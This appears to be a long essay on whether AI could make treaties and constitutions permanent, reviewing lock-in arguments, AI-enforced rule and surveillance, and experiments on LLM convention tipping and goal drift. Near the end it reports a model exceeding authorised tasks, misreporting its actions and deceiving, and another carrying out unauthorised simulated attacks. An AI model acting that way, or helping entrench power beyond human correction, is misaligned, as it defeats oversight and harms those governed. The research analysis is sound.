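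The end of growth could create new conflicts. In a growing economy, one group can gain without another losing. Karnofsky expects that once growth stopped, everyone would be concerned with how to divide what there was. If Rosa and colleagues are right that modern societies need growth to remain stable, institutions that had survived the explosion might fail when growth ended.

### A few years, decades or centuries

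A rapid phase of two or three years would be over before many institutions could respond to it. The EU, for example, took 38 months to adopt its AI Act after proposing it. In a phase that short, a few hurried, irreversible decisions would be a greater danger than the continual reopening of decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis and believed that his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within twenty-four hours. At ten times the speed, the thirteen-day crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

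The whole explosion might then look like an ordinary critical juncture. If it lasted three years and the resulting rules lasted sixty, the temporal leverage would be 20, slightly higher than for the Tokugawa settlement. Critical-juncture theory would need no revision, although rules written so quickly might serve the people living under them poorly.

Several decades of rapid change would be harder for institutions to cope with. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced robots to cause an *industrial explosion*, in which automated factories build more automated factories. In one of their examples, the stock of factories doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, industry would take about 33 years to grow 10,000-fold. (They think the peak rate could be much faster, and note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week.)

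In 33 years, someone could spend a whole career under rules that never last. By then, countries could be caught in the instability trap that Brinks and colleagues describe, and might stay in it after change slowed. A treaty's revision procedure would have to work dozens of times in a row while the states that had agreed to it grew at very different rates.

Rapid change that continued for centuries would be perpetual for practical purposes, since nobody alive at the start would see the end. Growth would have to be slower than 100 per cent a year, a rate that would use a billion times the sunlight Earth receives after 43 years. At 10 per cent a year, growth could last three centuries before reaching the same limit. Output would grow about seventeenfold every thirty years, far faster than in Victorian Britain but slowly enough for people to learn from the failure of one set of rules before they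 wrote the next.

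## The argument that AI could make a first settlement permanent

Institutions could settle before rapid change reaches a physical limit, because someone might use AI to fix one set of rules in place while everything else is still changing. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in detail that AGI would make it possible to record almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years and plausibly trillions.

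The paper is about what is feasible, with little on what is likely. It assumes AI at roughly human level, because the argument doesn't need superintelligence, and it allows that suitable systems might come some time after the first AGI. One of its examples of a rule that AI could preserve is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, so the argument would also apply to a treaty on military AI.

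Under the paper's definition, a treaty is locked in if rulers will almost certainly never scrap it, even if they could do so at any time. Finnveden and colleagues avoid defining lock-in by whether anyone can make a change, because it is hard to say what options an AI system has if its builders designed it not to want the change.

### Why governments have fallen so far

The paper discusses four causes that have ended governments in the past.

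| Cause | Example | How the cause might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government would leave no foreign states |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems don't age, and backup copies survive accidents |
| New technologies that favour new values | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | A coalition that already dominates could stay ahead despite new inventions, which would end at technological maturity |
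| Rebellion | Armies launch coups or decline to stop them | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials |

Finnveden and colleagues use the list to argue that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI, and they don't claim that it is complete. For example, it leaves out election defeats, which is how the founders of the Weimar Republic lost their majority. An AI enforcer could still have upheld the constitution, but it would have been doing so against most of the voters.

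It is also unclear how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which the paper also cites, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Removing most of the causes would make a settlement last longer, but not permanently. Suppose the four causes contributed equally to the hazard rate for national constitutions, which is roughly 3.6 per cent a year. Removing three would lower the rate to 0.9 per cent a year and raise the median life from 19 years to 77. Permanence would require removing all four, along with any causes not yet identified.

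### Copying a rule without errors

Written rules preserve only a little of what their writers thought. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind along with the rules. It could be an emulation, which is a working copy of a human brain on a computer, or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

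Computers can preserve such a record very accurately by keeping several copies and following the majority. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting some yes-or-no item wrong. A majority of three is wrong if two copies fail or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent

A majority of five copies can be wrong only if at least three fail, which has about a 0.001 per cent chance of happening. The next table extends this calculation to a system that compares its copies once a year for a million years and repairs the faulty ones each time.

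| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong in one year | Chance of at least one wrong majority in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 0.001% | Almost certain |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 29% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 1.2% |

So two more copies make a very large difference. The error-correcting codes used in practice need much less storage than whole copies do. Engineers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The protected version of a calculation with *w* steps needs a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even for very long calculations.

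All of these figures assume that the copies fail independently. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a single event corrupts every copy, the record has a 50% chance of lasting about 690 years, however many copies there are. Finnveden acknowledges that error correction doesn't help if a whole magnetic hard drive loses its magnetism. To guard against such losses, the paper proposes keeping copies in many places and replacing any that are damaged or lost, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

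Worldwide disasters are rare, but the risk adds up over a million years. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse from natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to do much better, because it wouldn't catch diseases and could use nuclear power or stored energy if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun for several years.

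Critics in online AI safety forums object that error correction gives a guarantee at one level of a system, and that enthusiasts wrongly extend it to other levels. A computer can detect that a stored digit has changed by comparing it with other copies. But there is no stored list of every effect an AI system should have on the world, so nobody can detect harmful effects this way. The paper partly agrees, saying that error correction protects the storage of data and the running of programs, but doesn't prevent changes that result from processing data correctly.

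### Applying a rule to things nobody foresaw

Suppose that a decade later, every copy of the military treaty still contains the rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon without a human order. A general in one state has given a single order in advance that covers any attack an AI system may detect. A general in another state approves each launch separately, but relies on an AI adviser whose recommendations he has never rejected. A third state has built a non-nuclear weapon that destroys cities. The signatories disagree about which of these states has broken the treaty, even though its text has not changed.

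Rapid change raises many more such questions. Suppose the enforcement system settles 99.9 per cent of new questions as the founders would have wanted. If it faces a thousand a year, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first year without a mistake. One mistake needn't ruin the treaty, but later rulings may build on it, as the European Court of Justice built on its own precedents. Asking several copies of one AI judge wouldn't help much, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

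The enforcement system also has to keep learning in order to do its job, and learning might change its goals. People's goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Engineers might be able to remove some of these causes from AI, but its goals are still defined by concepts such as "weapon" or "human order". If the system's understanding of a concept changes, its goal may change too.

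To limit this drift, Finnveden and colleagues would store the original AI judge and start a fresh copy for each difficult case. The copy could not have drifted since the founding because it would not have been running. The institution would start several copies and give each the evidence in a different order, to check whether the order, which should be irrelevant, affected the verdict. Less informed copies would question better informed ones to check whether new knowledge had led them to break a rule the founders never wanted broken. The institution would regularly reset AI systems doing everyday work to an earlier, tested state. Where a job required long experience, more recently reset systems would supervise the ones doing it.

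A judge restored to its state at the founding knows nothing that has happened since. If a century of technical progress takes a decade, a judge restarted in the tenth year needs a century of science explained to it before it can understand the case. Learning this exposes the judge to the influence that restarting it was meant to avoid, and whoever writes the explanation gains power over the verdict. The paper suggests letting some copies of the judge advise on what to tell the others, and says this may reduce the arbitrariness of that choice without removing it.

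Testing also can't rule out that an AI system will behave well only until it encounters something its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The paper proposes supervising the system closely whenever such an input appears and developing tools to read its goals directly from its internal workings. Researchers can test whether present AI systems keep their goals, but not over a thousand years.

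All this assumes that engineers can first solve the alignment problem, which means giving an AI system the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think permanence requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. The systems would not need to be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive if the institution had the power to ban better rivals. If engineers failed even at this, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with unintended goals would end up in charge, so ordinary politics would not resume.

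If a new idea kept causing disagreement among the judges, an institution that feared drift could stop them from considering it. In extreme cases it could halt philosophy, technology and social change, so that the rule would be easy to apply because no case would arise that the founders had not considered.

The paper describes its arguments about storing values and preventing outside disruption as solid, and those about aligning AI and preventing drift as less certain. It reports no known credible objection to total stability, but says it can't rule out every possible source of drift. It expresses especially high confidence that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because such a civilisation could stagnate completely. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel. The paper says this is more likely than not to be possible unless aliens interfere,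 and puts the probability at 20 per cent or more even on a cautious view. Its most confident claim is therefore about an institution that can end rapid change, and its case is weaker for one that stays the same while change continues.

### Whether anyone could dominate

A permanent institution would also have to resist people who wanted to end it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and can build as many loyal AI systems as it needs. Strikes and mutinies would then not threaten it, because it would not need anyone's cooperation.

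They consider assigning an AI system to watch every person on Earth, though they think much less would probably be enough. In 2022, computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching eight billion people 24 hours a day at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's present output. But the price of computing power has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After one such decade, the yearly cost would be between about $2 trillion and $120 trillion.

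Controlling only the most destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel would need fewer resources. The paper's main uncertainty here is computer security, since a hacker might be able to do worldwide damage if power were sufficiently centralised. The same centralisation protects the institution from other threats.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone would achieve such dominance. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) reviews William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which makes a shorter version of the argument. Hanson says the book confuses two processes: a power with stable values taking over the world, and competition eventually making some values much more common than others without anyone taking over.

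Hanson also argues that immortality produces neither a takeover nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Cities, companies and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it still "rots" and has to be repaired or replaced. He thinks only one scenario in the book could come close to producing a takeover, in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else, and he considers that unlikely.

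His point about immortality is a good objection to any argument that relies on immortality alone. *AGI and Lock-in* also relies on restarting, supervising and testing AI systems, which cities and companies can't do with the people who run them. But software often stops working because the systems around it have changed, and an institution with AI judges would face the same problem. The institution could avoid this by keeping everything around the judges the same, but that again means stopping change.

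Karnofsky also raises the problem of military competition. He believes lock-in is a real possibility but considers it one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He expects advanced technology to remove many sources of instability, such as death and rulers' limited knowledge of what their subjects do. He is less sure that it would remove war and the threat of war, since governments with advanced technology could still attack one another. The most ambitious and aggressive digital beings might then spread at the expense of the rest. Treaties could keep failing as long as that competition lasted, even though anyone could predict what kind of being would eventually prevail.

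### Constitutions and treaties enforced by AI

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), a later essay by MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then either let the AGI run the country or build all its military and police AI systems to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and restart the original to check that later systems had kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to an American Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

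He thinks a dominant power of this kind is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI, because an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If he is right, one country or alliance could reach that position by improving a little sooner than the rest, without the sudden takeover by a single system that Hanson describes.

Rival states could also bind each other by treaty without any one of them dominating. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems obeyed the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AGI's goals from the numbers that determine its behaviour. Both sides might want such a treaty to avoid the losses of war. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that states that don't trust each other's promises could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, and give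 those systems the weapons to enforce it.

Rapid change makes a treaty enforced by AI harder to maintain. States would have to inspect every relevant system, because one state could cheat with a single hidden data centre. If AI kept improving, the enforcement system would also need upgrades, or the signatories' newer systems would outclass it. The signatories would have to agree on each upgrade, and the state that expected to gain most from delay could withhold its consent. They could avoid these negotiations by banning any AI more capable than the enforcer, but then the treaty would have to stop progress in AI as well as govern its military use.

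*Defence-dominance*, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it, could also preserve a balance of power, because even weak states could survive. MacAskill concedes that it has always been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks it could last if it still held at technological maturity, especially between star systems, in which case whoever settled a star first could keep it indefinitely. This would make the division of territory permanent, but it would not stop the people in each territory from changing their own rules.

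People might not even want to change the rules. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, so a dictator could create a population that sincerely supports the regime. The regime would then need little enforcement. In the terms of Brinks and colleagues, the cost of obeying the rules would fall to almost nothing, because the population would have been designed to want what the rules require.

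MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. Suppose the long-run future will be either good or bad, and each is equally likely today. If the variance fell by a third by 2100, a well-informed observer could then put the odds at about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other. That would settle a great deal in one century but leave substantial uncertainty. The figure is MacAskill's own judgement rather than the output of a model.

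History has been in constant flux so far, and critics ask why this should change. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, counts the idea that societies are flexible early on and rigid later among the book's contentious claims. MacAskill's essay compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. The ball settles because friction slows it and nobody keeps pushing it, whereas politics, competition and new generations might keep changing society. The comparison therefore helps only if AI could remove these sources of change.

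### Does every society get stuck eventually?

Permanence might seem inevitable in the long run, even if it is unlikely in any given year. Finnveden and colleagues reason that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, we should expect it to end up in one eventually. If that chance were 1 per cent and societies could never leave the state, 63 per cent of them would be in it after 100 years and 95 per cent after 300.

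The conclusion depends on the chance of entry staying fixed and on there being no exits. Every row of the table starts with that chance at 1 per cent.

| What happens afterwards | In the stable state after 100 years | After 300 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance stays at 1% and there is no exit | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| Each society in the state has a 1% yearly chance of leaving it | 43% | 50% | 50% |
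| No exit, but the chance of entry falls slowly, to 0.5% after 100 years and 0.25% after 300 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| No exit, but the chance of entry falls by a fiftieth of its value every year | 35% | 39% | 39% |

A falling chance of entry therefore avoids the conclusion only if it falls fast enough. Exits matter just as much. If leaving is half as likely as entering, two thirds of societies are in the state at any time in the long run, but none of them stays forever. The engineering argument was supposed to establish whether AI could close every exit, so this argument can't help to establish that.

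The chance of entering a stable state could fall permanently to almost nothing. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if many stable states were once fairly likely and are now permanently very unlikely, society has already stabilised at least a little. That is reasonable, but this stability is very weak. A world that had permanently ruled out a global dictatorship would count even if it still rewrote all its treaties every year.

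MacAskill has a different argument, which he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their power for only 10 years. During that time they could find a way to secure it for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more, and so on, without ever needing a plan that would last forever.

The argument sounds as though it leads to permanence, but doubling the length of each stage isn't enough. If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of failure, the chance of surviving ten stages is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The risk in each stage has to shrink too. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves every time, the chance of surviving forever is

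0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

Each stage is twice as long as the last and half as risky, so the hazard rate has to fall by about three quarters from one stage to the next. It starts at about 1 per cent a year and must fall to about one in 26 million a year by the tenth stage, which lasts 5,120 years. MacAskill gives reasons why rulers could become more secure over time, but no reason to expect the risk to fall that fast.

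The weaker version would still be alarming because, although no such regime would be permanent, one could last long enough to seem so to the people living under it. With a constant 10 per cent risk per stage, ten stages take 10,230 years, and the regime has roughly even odds of lasting a thousand years.

The early stages of an intelligence explosion could be the most dangerous. Ten years might bring as many new weapons and shifts of power as a century does now. If rulers then stopped technical change, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a cautious institution might, the later stages would be much safer than the early ones.

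### Turmoil as a reason to seek permanence

Continual reopening could lead to AI-enforced permanence, although the two are rival predictions. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI speeds up wars and power shifts along with everything else, people will live through far more upheaval in one lifetime. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year has a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. If each year brought ten years' worth of turmoil, that chance would fall to about two in ten million. Even rulers who only wanted to die peacefully in office would then need institutions far more stable than any that exist today.

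Much of the cost of building lasting institutions would be fixed. Once states had set up central enforcement of their agreements and a way to check important AI systems continuously, making the arrangement last ten or a hundred times longer might cost little more. The founders could begin with a few decades of security and add more as their technology improved and they grew more confident in their values, so they wouldn't have to choose all their permanent rules at the start.

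MacAskill adds that an intelligence explosion could make biological weapons widely available and produce very persuasive new ideologies. Governments might respond with mass surveillance, which would also help them stay in power. If technology let people live indefinitely, rulers would have a selfish reason to secure their power for centuries.

The forum essay *a model of value drift* formalises part of this motive. In its model, each generation either settles a decision or leaves it to its successors, whose preferences may differ because of shocks such as political upheaval. When these shocks are random, a generation leaves the decision open only if the shocks are below a certain size. If an intelligence explosion made people expect larger shocks, more of them would prefer to settle decisions themselves. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, groups that expect to lose power have a similar motive.

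But turmoil also makes permanence harder to arrange. Finnveden and colleagues think that disagreement between powerful groups is a much larger obstacle than the cost. A coalition would have to form while its members' relative strength was changing, then trust AI systems that engineers had built in a hurry. If it took five years to build a reliable enforcer and coalitions lasted only one year, every attempt would fail. A single state that gained a large enough lead wouldn't need a coalition. Turmoil could therefore make an imposed settlement more likely while making a negotiated one less likely.

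A permanent institution might end the turmoil by removing its causes, so the rapid phase of an intelligence explosion might last only until someone became strong enough to stop it. The Tokugawa shogunate could restrict weapons in Japan but not abroad, whereas an institution that controlled the whole world could restrict them everywhere.

### Stable against everything except a vote

Finnveden and colleagues also describe a middle option, an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An AI enforcer could stop anyone from seizing power or rigging an election and still obey new rules that voters chose. In the military treaty, it would permanently protect the amendment procedure, but the signatories could still use that procedure to change the caps, the list of weapons and even the ban on launches without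 a human order.

Only constitutional rules would be permanent, so people could still correct mistakes. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that fixing today's best guesses forever could preserve errors that nobody can see yet. Some permanence may be needed to keep correction possible, because a society that could vote to make a dictator's rule permanent might eventually do so.

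An AI enforcer would still have to interpret the protected procedure. It might have to decide whether AI systems can vote, and whether ten copies of the same system have one vote or ten. If AI systems can vote, the government of a country with 50 million human voters could win every election by creating slightly more than 50 million AI voters designed to support it. The elections would follow the rules, but the human voters could no longer remove the government. Highly persuasive AI could have a similar effect without adding any voters.

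Hanson also objects to the long period of reflection that MacAskill's book recommends, in which humanity would stay safe and keep its options open before settling on any values. He thinks that any central power strong enough to protect that period and restrain competition would be dangerous. Competition might eventually make everyone's values alike, but he guesses that central powers would do it much faster, because many people want to lock in the values they already hold. MacAskill shares some of this concern in his essay, where he warns that a world government would lose the outside competition that has often forced governments to change. In the interview with Wiblin, he favoured having a coalition of democracies build superintelligence, which he considered safer than leaving it to any single actor.

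## Experiments on conventions among AI agents and on whether AI systems keep their goals

An AI system could uphold a treaty forever only if it kept the goals its builders gave it. AI agents could make rules less stable if they handled most dealings between states and companies and their conventions changed easily. Researchers have started to test both possibilities. In some experiments, a group of agents settles on a convention and a committed minority tries to overturn it. In others, an AI system receives a goal and then faces pressure to drop it.

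### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both players typed a name for it. Players earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own choices and their partners', and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon agreed on a name.

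The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. These confederates broke the convention on purpose, whereas in Young's model conventions tip when enough people happen to make the same mistake. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the players, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the others used the new name. In the other five groups, they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the others switched in all five. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

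Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to hold everywhere. Their results fit a model in which players base each choice on roughly their last twelve interactions, and in that model shorter memories make a convention easier to overturn. People may also be attached to real customs in a way the players weren't to these names, though the model predicts that this would raise the threshold only slightly.

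Memory in the model is a number of interactions, not a length of time. Two officials who deal with each other once every working day take more than two weeks to have twelve interactions. AI agents that exchange a message every second take twelve seconds, so a minority that persisted for a minute could replace everything the agents remembered.

### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. Each agent received the rules, a record of its last five interactions and a list of letters to choose from. Paired agents each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The instructions never mentioned a wider group, but groups of 24 agents still agreed on one letter out of ten, and did so by the fifteenth round with every model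 except the oldest.

The groups also had preferences that their members lacked. Given a choice between Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 with no memory of earlier rounds picked M 51 per cent of the time, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The agents responded differently to the same sequence of successes and failures depending on the letter involved, and these small differences built up as they played.

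Ashery and colleagues then started each group in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. In the table, the stronger letter is the one that groups chose more often when they started with no agreed letter.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed share needed to overturn the weaker letter | Committed share needed to overturn the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 21% | 21% |
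| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 2% (one agent) | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | None | 42% |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 46% | 67% |

Only Claude came close to the human figure. The comparison is rough because Centola and colleagues counted a convention as overturned when more than half of the other players had switched, while Ashery and colleagues required 95 per cent of recent interactions to match. The samples are also small, with ten runs per experiment and only three for Llama 3.

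The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even with no committed agents, so they would have ended up on M whichever letter they first agreed on. Claude groups held either letter equally firmly. If a company replaced the model behind a large population of agents, it might therefore make an established convention collapse, or make a fragile one secure, without anyone campaigning for the change. This is an inference, since every group in the experiment used copies of a single model throughout.

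### Larger populations and uneven networks

A treaty's signatories might use thousands of agents, not 24. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) estimated thresholds for large populations by putting agents' responses into a mathematical model. They used four language models and eight words for emotions, and tested every pair of words in both directions. In one DeepSeek population, a committed minority of 3 per cent could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63 per cent. For another pair, the population switched one way by itself, and no committed group, however large, could reverse the switch.

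Some word pairs had no stable convention. In populations running a small Llama model, even the smallest committed minority broke agreement on either word, but no minority could establish the other word. This resembles continual reopening on a small scale, and it happened without any technical change or change in the payoffs.

A committed group could sometimes reach a difficult target word by first getting an intermediate word adopted. Similarly, a state that couldn't persuade others to drop surprise inspections might propose a day's notice first, and then a month's. But fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller total committed share than the direct route.

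In all of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, limited who could meet whom. They used an earlier study's record of how four models, including GPT-4o, respond to each possible memory to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. On the most uneven network, which had 10,000 agents, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were scattered at random and 35 per cent if they held the worst-connected positions.

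An inspectorate's AI agents would probably be among the best connected, because they would deal with every signatory. Capturing them would be an efficient way to change how the treaty worked in practice. But the signatories would also know which agents to guard most closely.

The shape of the network occasionally changed which convention the agents adopted. GPT-4o populations choosing between "tall" and "short" almost always settled on "tall" when any agent could meet any other, and almost always on "short" when each agent had four fixed partners. Such a reversal happened in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. Agents in sparse networks also took up to twelve times as long to agree.

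### What the thresholds mean for institutions

A company that supplied a fifth of the world's AI agents could create a committed minority overnight with an update, whereas among people someone has to recruit its members one at a time. Suppose the signatories' agents answer inspectors' questions within an hour only because that has become the custom. If the company updated its agents to wait a week, the others might follow. Inspections would then become much less useful without any amendment to the treaty, a change Streeck and Thelen would call conversion.

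Conventions can also form quickly outside the laboratory. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents that were supposed to work separately within hours developed conventions for communicating, and within days had agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

These results are a much poorer guide to written rules. The games had no inspectors or amendment procedure, agents were penalized only for failing to match a partner, and no agent gained more from one word than from another. A ban on launching nuclear weapons without a human order has powerful supporters and opponents, and it would presumably take more than a few mismatched messages for an AI agent to abandon it. AI agents may therefore make everyday customs less stable while leaving constitutional rules mostly unchanged, at least until customs have changed so much that those rules no longer have any effect.

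The rewards in the experiments with language models also stayed the same throughout, whereas an intelligence explosion would keep changing them. Andreoni and colleagues studied changing preferences in groups of people in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. The players' preferences shifted gradually, so a norm that had once suited a group could become harmful, but anyone who abandoned it early was penalized for not conforming. Groups often kept the harmful norm to avoid the penalty for switching. They were more likely to abandon it when something helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. Rapid change may therefore leave an outdated convention in place for some time before the group reconsiders it.

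*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes social simulation with language models as an emerging but still unreliable method, because the models behave inconsistently and have their own biases. This is a serious problem for researchers who use language models as substitutes for people, but it matters less here, because the question is how AI agents would behave, and agents in real use may be just as inconsistent. A bigger problem is that even the 2026 studies used models well behind those now available, and the thresholds differ too much between models to infer a current model's threshold from these results.

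### Keeping a goal over a long task

An agent that enforces a group's conventions also has to keep its own goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They had four language models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent bought and sold shares each quarter while receiving news reports and emails that favoured a different goal, such as maximising profit. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal.

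Arike and colleagues calculated a drift score by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent spent 80 per cent of its budget on shares that suited its goal when undisturbed, but only 60 per cent under pressure, its score was 0.2. They ran each test 20 times.

All four models drifted. When their instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was low emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one removed most of the drift.

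The most effective messages appealed to qualities that developers train into their models, such as helpfulness. For example, an email might argue that higher profits would help pension funds. A state seeking a treaty exemption would probably make the same kind of appeal, telling the enforcer that a single exception would save lives.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then return to their original goal. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and more so the longer the temporary phase lasted. GPT-4o mini was already drifting a good deal after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters, when its record was over 90,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process).

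An enforcer would be in this position if the signatories suspended a cap during a war and expected the enforcer to restore it afterwards. The agents were generally worse at selling shares they should no longer have held than at avoiding buying new shares of the wrong kind. An enforcer with the same weakness would stop new violations but leave those from the war in place.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the agents' records. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they replaced only the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, the drift was stronger. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought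 the wrong shares when it continued its own record, but it began to do so when it continued GPT-4o mini's.

If this explanation is right, starting a fresh copy of the original AI judge for each case, as proposed, would remove one important cause of drift. This would work only if nobody gave the copy a long record of its predecessors' decisions, but without that record it would be harder for the copy to follow precedent, as the institution is supposed to do.

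Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs of the harder test. But if the runs were independent, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.2 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that an enforcer's failure rate was below one in a million, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the cases the enforcer would later face.

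The experiment also used only one simple setting, and Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare later models. The goals came from written instructions, not training, so the results can't show whether trained values would drift in the same way.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The latest evidence on whether AI systems stay within their instructions comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 but said on 28 September it had shelved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope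 and authorisation".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. A treaty enforcer would face the same problem. If a state refused to let inspectors into a data centre, a persistent enforcer might try to get in by exceeding its authority, while a more cautious one might give up.

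The decision shows that a newer model can be less reliable in this respect than the one before it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a similar finding for an earlier pair of models: in an independent test, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Making AI systems more capable therefore won't necessarily make them trustworthy enforcers.

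This is a strong reason not to let systems of this kind enforce a treaty now. It is much weaker evidence about what engineers could build later. OpenAI found the problem before release, and it plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the model. An enforcer would also have different requirements from a commercial product. Customers dislike an agent that keeps asking for permission, but under Finnveden and colleagues' argument, an enforcer can be slow and expensive, so it could stop and ask as often as necessary. Press accounts of the tests omit how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, so it is hard to judge how far it fell short.

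### Changing and keeping trained values

If a system's values come from training, further training might remove them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested how easily AI systems can retrain other AI systems to behave better. It covered ten common failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

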